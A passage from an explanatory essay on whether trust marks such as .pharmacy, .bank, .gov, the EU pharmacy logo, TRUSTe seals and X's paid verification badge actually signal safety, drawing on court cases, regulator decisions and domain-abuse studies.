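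PharmacyChecker, an American company founded in 2003, makes this case. It compares drug prices and accredits online pharmacies in several countries if they are licensed, require a prescription and sell no more than a 90-day supply. It points out that Eli Lilly, Merck and Pfizer helped pay for NABP's application to run the domain, and argues that the rules protect the drug industry's profits. It also argues that properly checked foreign sellers are safe, citing tests by the economist Roger Bate, who ordered medicines from online pharmacies over a decade. PharmacyChecker has its own interest in the matter, since it competes with NABP in accrediting pharmacies.

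NABP answers that a pharmacy should obey the law where the patient lives. It told ICANN that the domain assures patients that their medicine is "authorized for sale in their jurisdiction". It has also pointed to a trade report warning that many sellers claim to be in Canada but operate elsewhere. This warning is a good reason to check foreign sellers carefully, but it doesn't explain why a seller that passes the check should be treated like one that fails.

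The two sides disagree about what the mark should mean. NABP's rule is correct if the mark means "legal for you to buy from", but if it means "unlikely to harm you", the rule excludes some sellers that deserve it. NABP's publicity encourages people to read the mark both ways. In a television advertisement it ran in Canada, transcribed by Andruff, NABP listed international shipping as one sign of a "rogue website" and warned that rogue sites often sell fake medicines.

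PharmacyChecker took the dispute to court in 2019. In PharmacyChecker's *Complaint* (2019) it accused NABP, ASOP, the certification company LegitScript and two other groups of conspiring against it in breach of competition law, and it later accused NABP of false advertising as well. The results have been mixed:

- In March 2021 the New York court found it plausible that NABP's claims about safety, risk and legality were false or misleading, as the legal blogger Tushnet (2021), in *industry group's safety/risk/legality claims were plausibly false or misleading*, reports. That allowed the advertising claim to continue but did not decide it.
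- In September 2022 the court dismissed NABP's counterclaims about PharmacyChecker's own statements, because NABP had not shown that they harmed it, according to Perlman (2022), in *Counterclaims Nixed In Drug Price Checker's Antitrust Suit*.
- In March 2023 the judge, Karas (2023), in *Opinion & Order*, ruled for NABP and its remaining co-defendants on the competition claim. Bloomberg Law's *PharmacyChecker.com Loses Antitrust Case on Drug Import Legality* (2023) quotes his finding that PharmacyChecker's business was "completely or almost completely geared towards facilitating illegality". It therefore had no standing to sue.
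- LegitScript's part of the case had moved to Oregon, where LegitScript made the same argument and lost. An appeal court let the claim go forward in May 2025, according to MLex's *LegitScript must face US antitrust claims filed by PharmacyChecker* (2025).

The New York ruling supports NABP's view that the trade PharmacyChecker promotes is illegal. The court did not decide whether NABP and its allies had conspired, or whether the medicines were unsafe. By August 2023 only the advertising claim remained in the case, and NABP had asked the court to reject that too.

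A second dispute involved Canadawide Pharmacy, a Canadian pharmacy that, according to Andruff, sold only to Canadians. It applied for canadawidepharmacy.pharmacy in June 2017. NABP normally takes 60 days to review an application but took nearly six months to review this one, then refused it, citing "several connections" with a network of pharmacies that shipped drugs to places where they were not licensed. Canadawide complained to ICANN, which sent the case to three independent panellists.

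The panel ruled unanimously against NABP, in a report attached to *Notice of Breach of Registry Agreement* (Serad, 2018). It found that NABP had not explained what the connections were or produced evidence of them. NABP had written that Canadawide belonged to one of the groups "until recently", although its standards referred to current links. It also had not shown that Canadawide's website led to any of the offending sites. ICANN declared NABP in breach of its contract for failing to run the domain transparently. According to Andruff, NABP then sent Canadawide a longer explanation and ICANN closed the case in October 2018, but Canadawide still had no .pharmacy name. NABP's current standards define affiliates more fully and include companies that shared an owner with the applicant in the past twelve months.

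The panel found that NABP had refused Canadawide the domain without giving reasons that Canadawide could check or answer, but it did not find that Canadawide deserved the domain. Domain Incite's *pharmacy TLD faces action after losing complaint over Canadian drug peddler* noted at the time that NABP might therefore comply simply by disclosing its evidence.

### Europe's compulsory logo

The European Union requires every authorised online pharmacy to display a common logo. Clicking on it should take a visitor to the pharmacy's entry on the national regulator's official list. An illegal seller can copy the logo but won't have a genuine entry on the list, so the system depends on patients knowing the logo, clicking on it and noticing where the link takes them.

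Persson and colleagues surveyed 6,006 Swedish adults between 2022 and 2024 and found that 91% had never seen the logo. Of those who had bought medicines online in the past year, 14% knew it, compared with 3% of the others. About 90% of all respondents thought it important that the authorities had approved their medicines, but 51% of the buyers had not made any checks before buying. Most of the buyers who did check must have relied on something other than the logo, since so few knew it.

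Persson and colleagues conclude that many people are at risk of fraud. Their survey doesn't quite show that, because they didn't ask whether anyone had bought from an illegal site, and a Swede who always uses a well-known pharmacy is safe without recognising any logo. Only 26% of the people invited took part, but the survey is large, the sample mirrors the population by age, sex and region, and the results were similar in all three years.

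They also bear on the chain of five factors described earlier. The law makes all genuine pharmacies use the mark, so low adoption can't be what limits its effect. Suppose *u* and *b* both equal 1, and all 14% of buyers who had seen the logo also expected to find it. With the first example's invented rates for noticing and walking away, the logo would stop 0.14 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 5.6% of frauds. Universal adoption didn't make the logo widely known. Persson and colleagues note that Sweden had run no public campaign about it since 2008, though the government has now asked for one.

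Britain has moved away from logos. The GPhC ended its logo scheme for internet pharmacies in early 2026 because criminals might copy the logo, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Criminals cloned one in ten online pharmacy websites in past year* (2026). Illegal sellers had already copied the logos of regulators, including the GPhC's. In July the GPhC began a campaign that asks patients to look up pharmacies in its online register instead (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *GPhC launches campaign on risk of fake online pharmacies*, 2026). Criminals can't add anything to the register, but patients have to leave the seller's website to check it. The National Pharmacy Association wants the government to bring back the European system of a logo and an official list.

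### When a company reads the mark

Patients may not need to look for .pharmacy themselves if other companies check sellers for them. NABP publishes a list of accredited websites, which advertising platforms and financial institutions use for this purpose. Advertising platforms refuse advertisements from online pharmacies that can't show an accepted certificate. Card networks can also refuse to treat an uncertified seller as a legitimate merchant, which makes it harder for that seller to take card payments.

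These checks don't depend on the patient noticing anything, and they also affect people who want to buy illegally. APhA's *One-third of consumers would ignore laws against buying from online pharmacies* describes a survey in which almost 35% of respondents said they would probably go on buying from such sites even though the rules forbid it. A buyer like that will ignore a missing .pharmacy ending but may give up if the payment fails.

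Sources disagree about which companies accept which credentials. Catizone wrote that Google, Bing, Yahoo and Twitter required pharmacies to have a .pharmacy name to advertise, and that Visa and Mastercard recognised it. In 2026 NABP's list of platforms where accredited pharmacies can advertise also included Reddit, TikTok and Snapchat. But Storbie's *NABP and LegitScript Accreditation*, a vendor's guide for pharmacies, lists TikTok, Snapchat and Microsoft, which owns Bing, as accepting LegitScript's certificate but not NABP's. The answer depends on each company's own rules, which change.

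The checks also cover only the routes that those companies control. An illegal seller can still appear in unpaid search results, post on social media, send messages or ask for a bank transfer. To close some of these gaps, the GPhC asked search engines and social media companies at a meeting in Parliament in June 2026 to put registered pharmacies first and remove illegal ones faster. It also asked payment companies to block transactions, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Social media companies must prioritise registered pharmacies to protect patients, says regulator* (2026). At the same meeting, the head of the Patients Association cited research that found people turn to unregulated sellers mainly because they have difficulty getting care. If so, some people will look for another illegal seller when theirs is removed.

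There seems to be no published study of how much illegal trade these rules have stopped. NABP's failure rate doesn't measure this, because a site that has lost its advertisements and card payments still counts as one illegal site. Researchers could place test orders with a sample of illegal sellers before and after a card network tightens its rules, and record how many orders go through and how they were paid for.

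Enforcement by companies also means that a wrong refusal does more harm to a pharmacy. Andruff complained that a pharmacy without the domain could not simply choose another ending, because it would also lose access to advertising and card payments. If Storbie is right, a pharmacy can also get that access with LegitScript's certificate. That would help a pharmacy that NABP had refused by mistake, but probably not one that sends medicines to Americans from abroad, since LegitScript argued in court that PharmacyChecker's business promoted illegal imports.

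## When the entry check fails or is loosened

fTLD reports no abuse in .bank, and NABP's critics complain mostly about pharmacies it has refused. Checks elsewhere have let the wrong people in. Sometimes an impostor fooled the checker or took over a genuine member's account. In other cases the operator of the mark decided to ask less of applicants, or began selling the mark to almost anyone.

### A fake mayor in .gov

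Only American government bodies, from federal agencies to small towns, may hold a .gov name. Until 2021 the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal agency, decided who qualified. *It's Way Too Easy to Get a .gov Domain Name* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019), by the security journalist Brian Krebs, describes how an anonymous researcher got past the GSA's check.

The researcher chose Exeter, a small town in Rhode Island whose website had a .us address. He copied some of its letterhead from the internet, filled in the application in the mayor's name, and gave a Google phone number and a Gmail address he had made up. He told Krebs that only the mayor's name was real. GSA issued exeterri.gov on 14 November 2019, and he put a copy of the town's website on it.

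GSA phoned the town only on 24 November, ten days after it granted the name and four days after Krebs asked about it. The researcher is anonymous, but someone at the town clerk's office confirmed the call.

GSA would probably have caught him if it had called the town before approval, using a number it had found itself. John Levine, a domain expert and former village mayor, suggested to Krebs that GSA ask the state governments, which know all their municipalities and how to reach the people in charge. fTLD does something similar when it contacts a bank's top executives.

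Exeter was an easy target partly because it had no .gov name. At the time only half of the ten largest American cities had one, and houston.gov and philadelphia.gov were still available. When adoption is low, an impostor can claim names that genuine organisations have not registered.

The name could have fooled companies as well as residents. The researcher used it to register for the system through which police ask Facebook for users' data, though he says he did not abuse the access. If a company accepts a .gov address as proof of identity, a mistake by the registry can put the company's users at risk.

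Even a few wrong approvals can outweigh the good a mark does. In the first worked example, the mark stopped 24 of 1,000 frauds. Suppose the fraudsters behind 12 of the 1,000 obtain the mark, and it lets each of them deceive three people instead of one. The 24 extra victims cancel out the 24 people the mark saved. The threefold increase is invented, but on these assumptions a mark that few people look for does more harm than good once more than 1.2% of frauds carry it.

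GSA tightened its process within four months, as KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported. From 10 March 2020 it required a notarised signature on the application letter, according to TechRadar's *US government tightens vetting for .gov domain registration*. Congress then gave .gov to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had asked for the job after the Exeter case. CISA (2021) announced the transfer in March 2021. The bill also required CISA to keep a continuous inventory of the domain's active sites and services, according to *Senate Report 116-192*.

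CISA now makes first-time applicants prove who they are through Login.gov, a government identity service, with a state-issued ID, a Social Security number and a phone number. Its staff may then take several weeks to evaluate the request. CISA also publishes a list of all .gov names, so a town can check whether somebody has registered one on its behalf.

An impostor today would therefore have to use his own identity or steal one, which is much riskier than inventing a Gmail address. The ID check doesn't show that the applicant speaks for the town, so CISA has to establish that separately. If Login.gov can't confirm applicants' identities, CISA's *We're unable to confirm your identity through Login.gov* tells them to write from a work email address with details of their organisation instead. An attacker who had broken into a town clerk's mailbox could do this too, although CISA's staff might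 still catch him when they evaluated the request.

No entry check helps much once a thief controls a genuine member's account. In November 2024 the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked government mailboxes to send companies fake emergency demands for customers' data. Companies sometimes answer such demands without a court order because a life may be at risk, so much of a fake demand's credibility comes from the genuine government address. In 2022 the FBI reported that criminals were also selling or giving away logins to American college networks, which use .edu addresses, and in 2023 scammers posted advertisements for hacking services on state, county and university websites. Even an annual re-check like fTLD's would miss a thief who holds a mailbox for a week. These cases don't show whether hackers take over .gov and .edu accounts more often than others.

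### Registries that widen their rules

Levine told Krebs that everyone outside the federal government was once supposed to register in .us, until somebody decided to let states and towns into .gov. The change made .gov useful to many more public bodies, but GSA then had to judge applications from thousands of small towns it had never dealt with.

Commercial registries also gain from admitting more people, because they earn a fee on every name. The .pro domain, launched in 2004, at first admitted only licensed doctors, lawyers and accountants. It later admitted other licensed professions, and in November 2015 its registry dropped the licence requirement, so anyone can now buy a .pro name. At least one registrar had already got around the old rule by holding names itself and letting customers without a licence use them.

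When the .jobs domain opened in 2005, employers could register only their own company names, so a visitor to acme.jobs could tell whose vacancies were on the page. In 2010 ICANN let the registry, Employ Media, loosen this rule and offer other kinds of names, and thousands of city and occupation names went to a single job-board project. ICANN then accused Employ Media of breaching its contract, and the two settled in 2012.

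Strict rules are expensive for a registry, which has to pay for the checks and has fewer possible customers. fTLD can run a domain as small as .bank partly because banks will pay a high price for a name. A self-employed accountant probably wouldn't, so a registry for professionals has to find many more buyers.

Users can easily miss this kind of change because the domain ending stays the same. Someone who learned in 2010 that .pro meant a licensed professional would be wrong about names sold today. Licensed professionals who bought .pro names under the old rules also lost some of what they had paid for.

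### Seals that the wrong sites bought

Paid website seals offer better evidence about lax checks, because the economist Benjamin Edelman measured how trustworthy the sites carrying them were. He studied two American privacy seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009). One came from TRUSTe, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year, and the other from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, a network of local business associations.

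A seal tells visitors something useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. If *s* stands for "has the seal" and *t* for "is trustworthy", the condition is

P(s | t) > P(s | not t).

Edelman shows that this condition holds exactly when sites with the seal are trustworthy more often than sites without it. If a certifier checks very little, the condition can fail through adverse selection, in which the applicants most eager for something are those the seller should least want to have it.

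To test the condition, Edelman took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, and compared the seal holders' names with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave a different email address to every sign-up form it found, to see how much junk mail followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. The results were:

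| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By these counts, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but a visitor who saw it should have become slightly more suspicious.

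One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's customers ran complicated sites, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore looked separately at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker among those sites but still statistically significant.

BBBOnLine's result is less certain because it depends on three bad sites, compared with about seven expected at the general rate. A gap that small could easily be chance. Edelman writes that the seal's good result holds up among the more complicated sites, but the estimate for that group is negative, though not statistically significant. The evidence that BBBOnLine avoided TRUSTe's problem is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its seal identified safer sites.

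TRUSTe's members seem to have become less trustworthy over time. By SiteAdvisor's ratings, none of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These lists probably include less popular sites that SiteAdvisor had tested less, which would explain why the last figure is below 5.4%. Edelman had no old ratings, so he applied recent ones to the old lists. Bad sites that had since closed may therefore be missing, which would make the early years look better than they were.

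A less trustworthy site may gain more from a seal than a trusted one. Suppose a seal brings a famous shop, whose visitors already trust it, 100 extra customers a year, worth $20 each. At $7,999 the seal isn't worth buying. An unknown site that sells its customers' email addresses might gain 1,000 customers, each worth more to it than to an honest shop, so it would buy the seal. An honest unknown shop would also gain, so a seal can still help if the certifier makes dishonest sites change their behaviour or leave. But TRUSTe mostly relied on applicants' own descriptions of their practices. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* adds that questionable companies may have the money for a seal when honest small ones don't.

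Adverse selection should eventually destroy a seal's value, since visitors would learn to ignore it and sites would stop paying for it. According to Edelman, this hadn't happened because some visitors learn slowly and others never learn. Later members could benefit from the reputation that TRUSTe's respectable early members had given the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings in a reply to an early version of the study. It said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It called SiteAdvisor a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and said that it sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four bad sites Edelman had singled out had left the programme, and that a third, FunWebProducts, had appeared on its member list only because of a database error.

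Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two departed companies had held its certificate for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight, and that similar listing errors had lasted 17 months or more. He had a connection to declare because he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe's point about privacy is partly valid. Its seal meant that a site followed its own privacy policy, and a site could do that and still send users hundreds of emails a week. One certified site, Maxmoolah, sent 485 a week to a single test address. But TRUSTe marketed the seal as a sign of trust, and visitors had little reason to read it so narrowly. This resembles the disagreement over whether .pharmacy means "legal" or "safe". TRUSTe's enforcement also looked weak by its own standards. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had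 concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual re-checks in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe settled.

BBBOnLine's stricter approach did not spread. Its website listed 631 certificates, while Datamation reported more than 2,400 for TRUSTe. BBBOnLine's applicants faced delays, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

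### The badge that Twitter began to sell

Twitter, now X, launched its verified badge in 2009 because impostors were posing as celebrities. Applicants had to confirm their identity and show that their account was authentic and "notable", according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which found X's use of the badge deceptive. On 9 November 2022, less than two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began giving the same badge to anyone who paid $7.99 a month.

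Accounts with the new badge soon impersonated Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James, the games company Valve and the drug maker Eli Lilly. The fake Eli Lilly account announced that insulin was now free. Twitter paused sales after two days. It resumed them in December, requiring a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old, and in 2023 it began removing old badges from people who didn't subscribe. Before the launch, Twitter's staff had written a long document warning that people would abuse the badge, but the company largely ignored it, according to press reports cited by the Commission.

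X later checked names and profile pictures against those of existing verified accounts, and its staff looked for signs of impersonation. The Commission calculated from X's figures on applications and staff that each review took no more than 53 to 79 seconds on average. That may be enough time to spot a stolen photograph, but not to find out who owns an account. The new criteria required an account to be "non-deceptive" instead of "authentic", so anonymous and fictitious accounts could also have the badge.

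A platform can charge for a badge without weakening the check. Meta sells one on Facebook and Instagram but requires government ID. X has offered an ID check since 2023 but made it optional. The notice on accounts that pass differs from the ordinary one only by the letters "ID".

The same kind of selection that Edelman found seems to have happened on X. Madelyne Xiao and colleagues analysed 2.85 million accounts in work cited by the Commission, and found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies became more likely to have the badge after the change. The fee makes mass spam more expensive, as an expert told the Commission, but $8 is trivial for a government trying to influence an election or a fraudster who expects to take far more from a single victim. In one case, a travel company's customer who complained about a missing refund got a reply from a fake company account with the badge.

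X also ranks subscribers' replies higher, so the badge affects even people who never look at it. When the check is weak, software that acts on the mark spreads the harm, in this case by showing unvetted accounts to more people.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Of that, €45 million was for the badge, and the rest was for failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission found that X had kept the old badge's look and wording but removed the check behind it, so users thought accounts were "meaningfully vetted" when they weren't. It gave X 90 working days to stop calling accounts verified unless it had reliably checked them, to explain the badge more clearly and to end misleading amplification. X could keep selling a badge if it was honest about what the badge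 meant.

X argued that news coverage had made the change widely known, and that a banner it showed in Europe between May and September 2025 had received 90 million impressions. The Commission replied that each user saw the banner only once, and that the misleading design remained. X also attacked a survey by Xiao's team in which more than half of respondents wrongly thought the badge still required proof of identity. The survey had a small American sample and took place soon after the change, so it can't show how many Europeans were mistaken in 2025. But X had done no research of its own, and had admitted in a risk assessment that some users might mistake the badge for proof of identity.

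X's best argument was that the old system had made mistakes too. Twitter paused verification in 2017 because of confusion over what the badge meant, and in 2021 it stopped a wider version after verifying some fake accounts. But the old system tried to confirm identity, while the new one labeled accounts "verified" without identifying their owners. The Commission did not estimate how much money people lost to accounts with the badge, so its decision is evidence of deception but doesn't measure the harm.

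The Commission didn't publish the decision. Republicans on a US House committee made it public in January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). On 16 February two X companies, their parent X.AI Holdings and Musk brought three court cases against the decision (heise online, 2026, *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" (The Record). In September the US Justice Department applied to support X, arguing that the Commission had tried to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). The court had not ruled by then.

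### Who pays the checker

TRUSTe, X and the .pro registry all took money from the people they were supposed to screen. Edelman points out that a certifier earns a fee only when it approves a site, so strictness costs it money in the short run.

Who pays the fee can't be the whole explanation. fTLD, NABP and BBBOnLine also charged applicants, and GSA approved the fake mayor with no commercial reason to do so. It may matter more who suffers when the checker is wrong. Banks' trade groups oversee fTLD, and their members would be among the first to suffer if a fraudster got a .bank name. GSA's mistake put the residents of Exeter at risk, along with the Facebook users whose data the impostor might have requested. TRUSTe's mistakes harmed visitors, and it told them in its terms not to rely on the seal at all. This explanation rests on a handful of cases, and stricter checkers may differ in other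 ways, but it fits those cases better than who pays the fee.

Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes, or requiring them to publish complaints. X's fine partly applies the first idea, since the Commission held Musk personally liable for it along with his companies. But the money goes to the Commission, so a traveller cheated by a fake account with a badge gets none of it.

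## Whether restricted domains have less abuse

Edelman tested TRUSTe's seal by comparing sites with and without it. Several research groups have similarly compared restricted and open domains by counting how many names in each appear on blocklists. Their evidence on whether users are safer is indirect and mostly concerns where fraudsters go when one domain excludes them.

### The 2017 study for ICANN

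ICANN began adding hundreds of new top-level domains in 2013. In 2017 Korczyński and colleagues reported on how criminals had used them, in a study commissioned by an ICANN review team. They matched eleven blocklists of spam, phishing and malware from 2014 to 2016 against registration records, and used regression to find which features of a top-level domain were associated with more abuse.

The regression covered 521 new domains. Each was coded by how restricted it was: 1 for generic domains such as .xyz, 2 for geographic ones such as .berlin, 3 for community ones such as .pharmacy, and 4 for brand domains, which a company such as Google runs for its own use. Korczyński and colleagues left out most brand domains because the public can't buy names in them. Their model also accounted for a domain's size and how many of its names were broken, signed with DNSSEC or parked (showing only advertisements).

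The model has the form

expected number of blocklisted names = e^(a + b × restriction code + other terms),

so each step up the restriction scale multiplies the expected number by e^b. On the phishing list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, b was −0.54, and

e^(−0.54) ≈ 0.58.

A domain one step more restricted would therefore have about 42% fewer phishing names, other things being equal. Two steps, from an open domain to a community one, would leave about a third as many (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34). Two other phishing lists gave coefficients of −0.40 and −0.76, or ratios of 0.67 and 0.47. The estimates are imprecise. The coefficient behind the 42% figure has a standard error of 0.22, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.90.

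Korczyński and colleagues then separated maliciously registered names from hacked ones. They treated a name as malicious if it reached a blocklist within three months of registration or contained a well-known brand or a misspelling of one. The coefficient for malicious names was −0.78, or about 54% fewer such names per step. The coefficient for hacked names was −0.23, which was not statistically significant.

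This is the expected pattern, since an entry check can't stop anyone from hacking a site whose owner has passed it. But the evidence for a difference is weaker than the two results suggest. The gap between the coefficients is only about 1.6 times its standard error (treating the estimates as independent), so restriction could have had a similar effect on both kinds of name.

The coefficients for the malware lists were also negative, but none was statistically significant. Hacking can't fully explain the lack of significance, since most malware names in the new domains were registered maliciously. A few large campaigns probably made the malware counts too erratic to show a pattern. In late 2015, for example, .win alone accounted for 60% of all the maliciously registered malware names in the study.

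The restriction code is the weakest part of the design. It treats the step from generic to geographic domains as equal to the step from geographic to community domains, and it records the type of domain instead of what the registry checks. Some generic domains have entry rules, and community domains vary in how strictly they apply theirs. The model also had no price data, so if restricted domains cost more, some of the apparent effect of restriction may be due to price.

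The abuse rates are now out of date. *Not What It Used To Be*, by Szurdi, Ramesh and colleagues, followed the same generation of domains using website classifications from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The share of malicious names rose from 1.6% in June 2021 to 11.6% in September 2025.

### Restrictions, contact checks and discounts

Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025) added price to the analysis in *INFERMAL*. They started with 534,000 phishing addresses that appeared on three lists between August 2023 and January 2024. They kept only domain names that were listed within 90 days of registration and then removed from the domain name system, which usually means that a registry or registrar judged them malicious. Matching these to price data left 14,474 names, in 165 top-level domains and from 31 registrars.

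Their unit of comparison was a registrar paired with an ending, such as NameSilo selling .top names. They estimated how the number of malicious names in 1,066 such pairs varied with the terms of sale:

| Feature of the sale | Difference in malicious names |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Each dollar of discount | 49% more |
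| Each dollar off the ordinary price | 6.6% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Software interface for opening accounts or registering names | 401% more |
| Free website certificates | 81% fewer |

The model also includes price, so the 63% doesn't simply reflect restricted names costing more. But these are associations between registrars' practices and abuse, and some of them can't be causal. Free certificates are useful to phishers, so there is no obvious reason offering them would drive phishers away. Registrars that offer them probably differ in other ways that matter. Similarly, a fraudster can get a disposable email address in minutes, so the 70% difference for contact checks may partly reflect that registrars which make these checks are more careful in general.

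Nosyk and colleagues also fitted a second model, which compared the malicious names with about 15,400 harmless ones registered in the same period. In this model, restrictions were associated with only 19% lower odds that a name was malicious, a much smaller difference than in the first model.

The 63% describes the number of malicious names a registrar sells under an ending, and the model behind it doesn't account for how many names the registrar sells in total. The 19% describes the mix of malicious and honest names. Restrictions also discourage honest buyers, so the number of malicious names can fall a lot while the mix changes little.

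Suppose an open domain ending has 1,000 honest names and 100 malicious ones, so the odds that a name is malicious are 0.1. Restrictions that removed 63% of the malicious names would leave 37. If the odds fell by only 19%, to 0.081, about 457 honest names would remain (37 ÷ 0.081), so more than half of the honest buyers would have gone too. The two models used different data, so this example only shows how both results could hold at once.

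A 19% reduction is too small to help a visitor much in judging the odds that a site is safe. But the average restriction in this study is far weaker than a check of a banking licence. Nosyk and colleagues combined 14 kinds of restriction, including rules about which country a buyer lives in, into one variable. The study's pairs of registrar and domain ending also appear to come from its list of malicious names. If so, the study would leave out any ending in which nobody registered a malicious name, and would understate how much the strictest rules reduce abuse.

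### How many cases .bank should have had

Neither study gives a rate for .bank, but other figures make it possible to estimate how much abuse a domain of its size would normally have. DNSRF's *New gTLD Abuse Analysis* (2025) comes from the DNS Research Federation, a research organisation. It used the Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house for reports of scams and other threats, to find what share of names in each kind of domain attracted a report between 20 March and 20 June 2025. (DNSRF's text describes the calculation upside down, but the percentages make sense only as reported names divided by registered names.)

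| Kind of domain | Share of names reported |
|---|---|
| Generic words, such as .top and .xyz | 0.68% |
| All new domains | 0.618% |
| Geographic | 0.119% |
| Community | 0.07% |
| Non-Latin scripts | 0.04% |
| Country codes, such as .dk | 0.024% |
| Older domains, such as .com | 0.019% |
| Brand | 0% |

Community domains had about a tenth of the abuse rate of open generic ones, but nearly four times the rate of the older domains, where most names are in .com, which is open to anyone. Domains in non-Latin scripts had a lower rate than community domains, which DNSRF attributes to low use. A low rate may therefore mean only that fraudsters have no interest in a domain.

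Older domains such as .com appear to have little abuse partly because most of their names have belonged to the same holders for years. Criminals rarely renew their names, so abuse is concentrated among new ones. The consulting firm Interisle (2026) found that 4.9% of the .com names sold in 2025 had appeared on a blocklist by the end of April 2026. Abuse in .com is therefore substantial when measured against recent sales instead of all existing names.

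fTLD reported 4,361 names in .bank in early 2024. At each of DNSRF's rates, a domain of that size would have had this many reported names in the 90 days or so of the study:

- At the average for new domains: 4,361 × 0.00618 ≈ 27.
- At the community rate: 4,361 × 0.0007 ≈ 3.
- At the rate for older domains: 4,361 × 0.00019 ≈ 0.8.

A quarter with no cases would be very surprising in an average new domain but unremarkable in an older domain like .com. If reports arrived independently at the older domains' rate, the chance of a quarter with none would be e^(−0.83) ≈ 0.44. The comparison with older domains is fairer in at least one respect, because .bank has been shrinking since 2015 and so must consist largely of names that banks have held for years.

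Even the 27 overstates how surprising a quarter with no reports would be. Reports don't arrive independently, because criminals buy names in batches. Interisle estimates that 88% of the names sold in 2025 that ended up on blocklists belonged to batches of ten or more. So a few gangs can account for most of the average while many domains have no abuse. About a third of the new domains that Korczyński and colleagues studied had no names on the spam blocklists in the last quarter of 2016, and most of those domains were open.

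fTLD's claim of zero cases covers more than nine years, though, which makes luck a much less likely explanation. At the older domains' rate, .bank would have had about 23 reported names in its first seven years. The like-for-like figure is not zero but nine, because DNSRF counts reports without confirming them and fTLD had received nine, all of which it says were mistakes. Nine against 23 suggests that .bank is cleaner than .com, but the comparison is rough. It applies 2025 rates to earlier years, and the Global Signal Exchange probably collects many reports that would never have reached fTLD. The record is strong evidence that .bank is cleaner than the typical new domain and modest evidence that it is cleaner than .com.

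### Price, size and vetting

.bank is small and expensive as well as closed, and any of these could keep criminals away.

Small size doesn't seem to be enough to keep abuse low in a domain. Interisle picked .gift at random from a list of small open domains that had no history of abuse. It held 5,977 names in September 2025, not many more than .bank, and 528 of the names created there in 2024 and 2025 had reached blocklists. By comparing registration times, servers and patterns in the names, Interisle found 332 more that had probably been bought by the same people who bought the blocklisted ones. In .forsale, which had 5,472 names at the end of 2025, 46% of the names created that year reached blocklists.

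Price matters more than restricted eligibility. Nearly half of the malicious names in the INFERMAL study cost $2 or less, while a standard .bank name costs about $999 a year. Phishers need many names because each stays online for only about an hour, on average, after reaching a blocklist, according to INFERMAL. A hundred names cost $200 at $2 each and about $99,900 at the .bank price, so .bank would be too expensive for mass phishing even if anyone could register a name.

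But price explains only about 6% of the variation in abuse across the new domains. Szurdi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between a domain's cheapest price for a name and the share of its names that were malicious. They suggest that cheap names are now so plentiful that criminals choose between them on other grounds, such as weak identity checks and easy bulk buying.

A high price also does little to stop a fraudster who expects a large return from one victim. FUNNULL supplied web addresses and hosting to scammers, and Americans who reported losses to investment scam sites linked to it lost more than $150,000 each on average. A gang with victims like that would find $999 a small price for larkmoor-accounts.bank, but fTLD's checks would stop it from getting the name.

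Vetting also removes the conveniences that were associated with the most abuse in INFERMAL. Because fTLD checks each .bank application first, a gang can't use a program to register thousands of names overnight. Part of the benefit of a strict check may come from this delay, even if the checker is poor at spotting impostors.

The .sbs domain was originally restricted and run by an Australian broadcaster, the Special Broadcasting Service. The registry company ShortDot bought it in 2021 and opened it to the public that June. By September 2025, Szurdi and colleagues classified 28.5% of its names as malicious, and the cheapest cost $0.94. The effect of opening the domain can't be separated from the effect of the low price in this case, and may not be separable in principle, because price affects abuse only once the entry rules let fraudsters buy names.

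The closest comparison for .bank is perhaps .loan, a financial ending with minimal requirements for buyers. It grew from 7,000 names in January 2024 to 132,258 in September 2025, when 58% of them were on blocklists. Interisle put the abusive share at more than 82% after adding names that appeared to belong to the same batches as the blocklisted ones. Names in .loan cost as little as $2.99, so this comparison also doesn't separate the effect of vetting from that of price. INFERMAL is the best evidence that restrictions reduce abuse at a given price, but its estimates cover much weaker restrictions than those of .bank.

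### Whether fraud falls or moves

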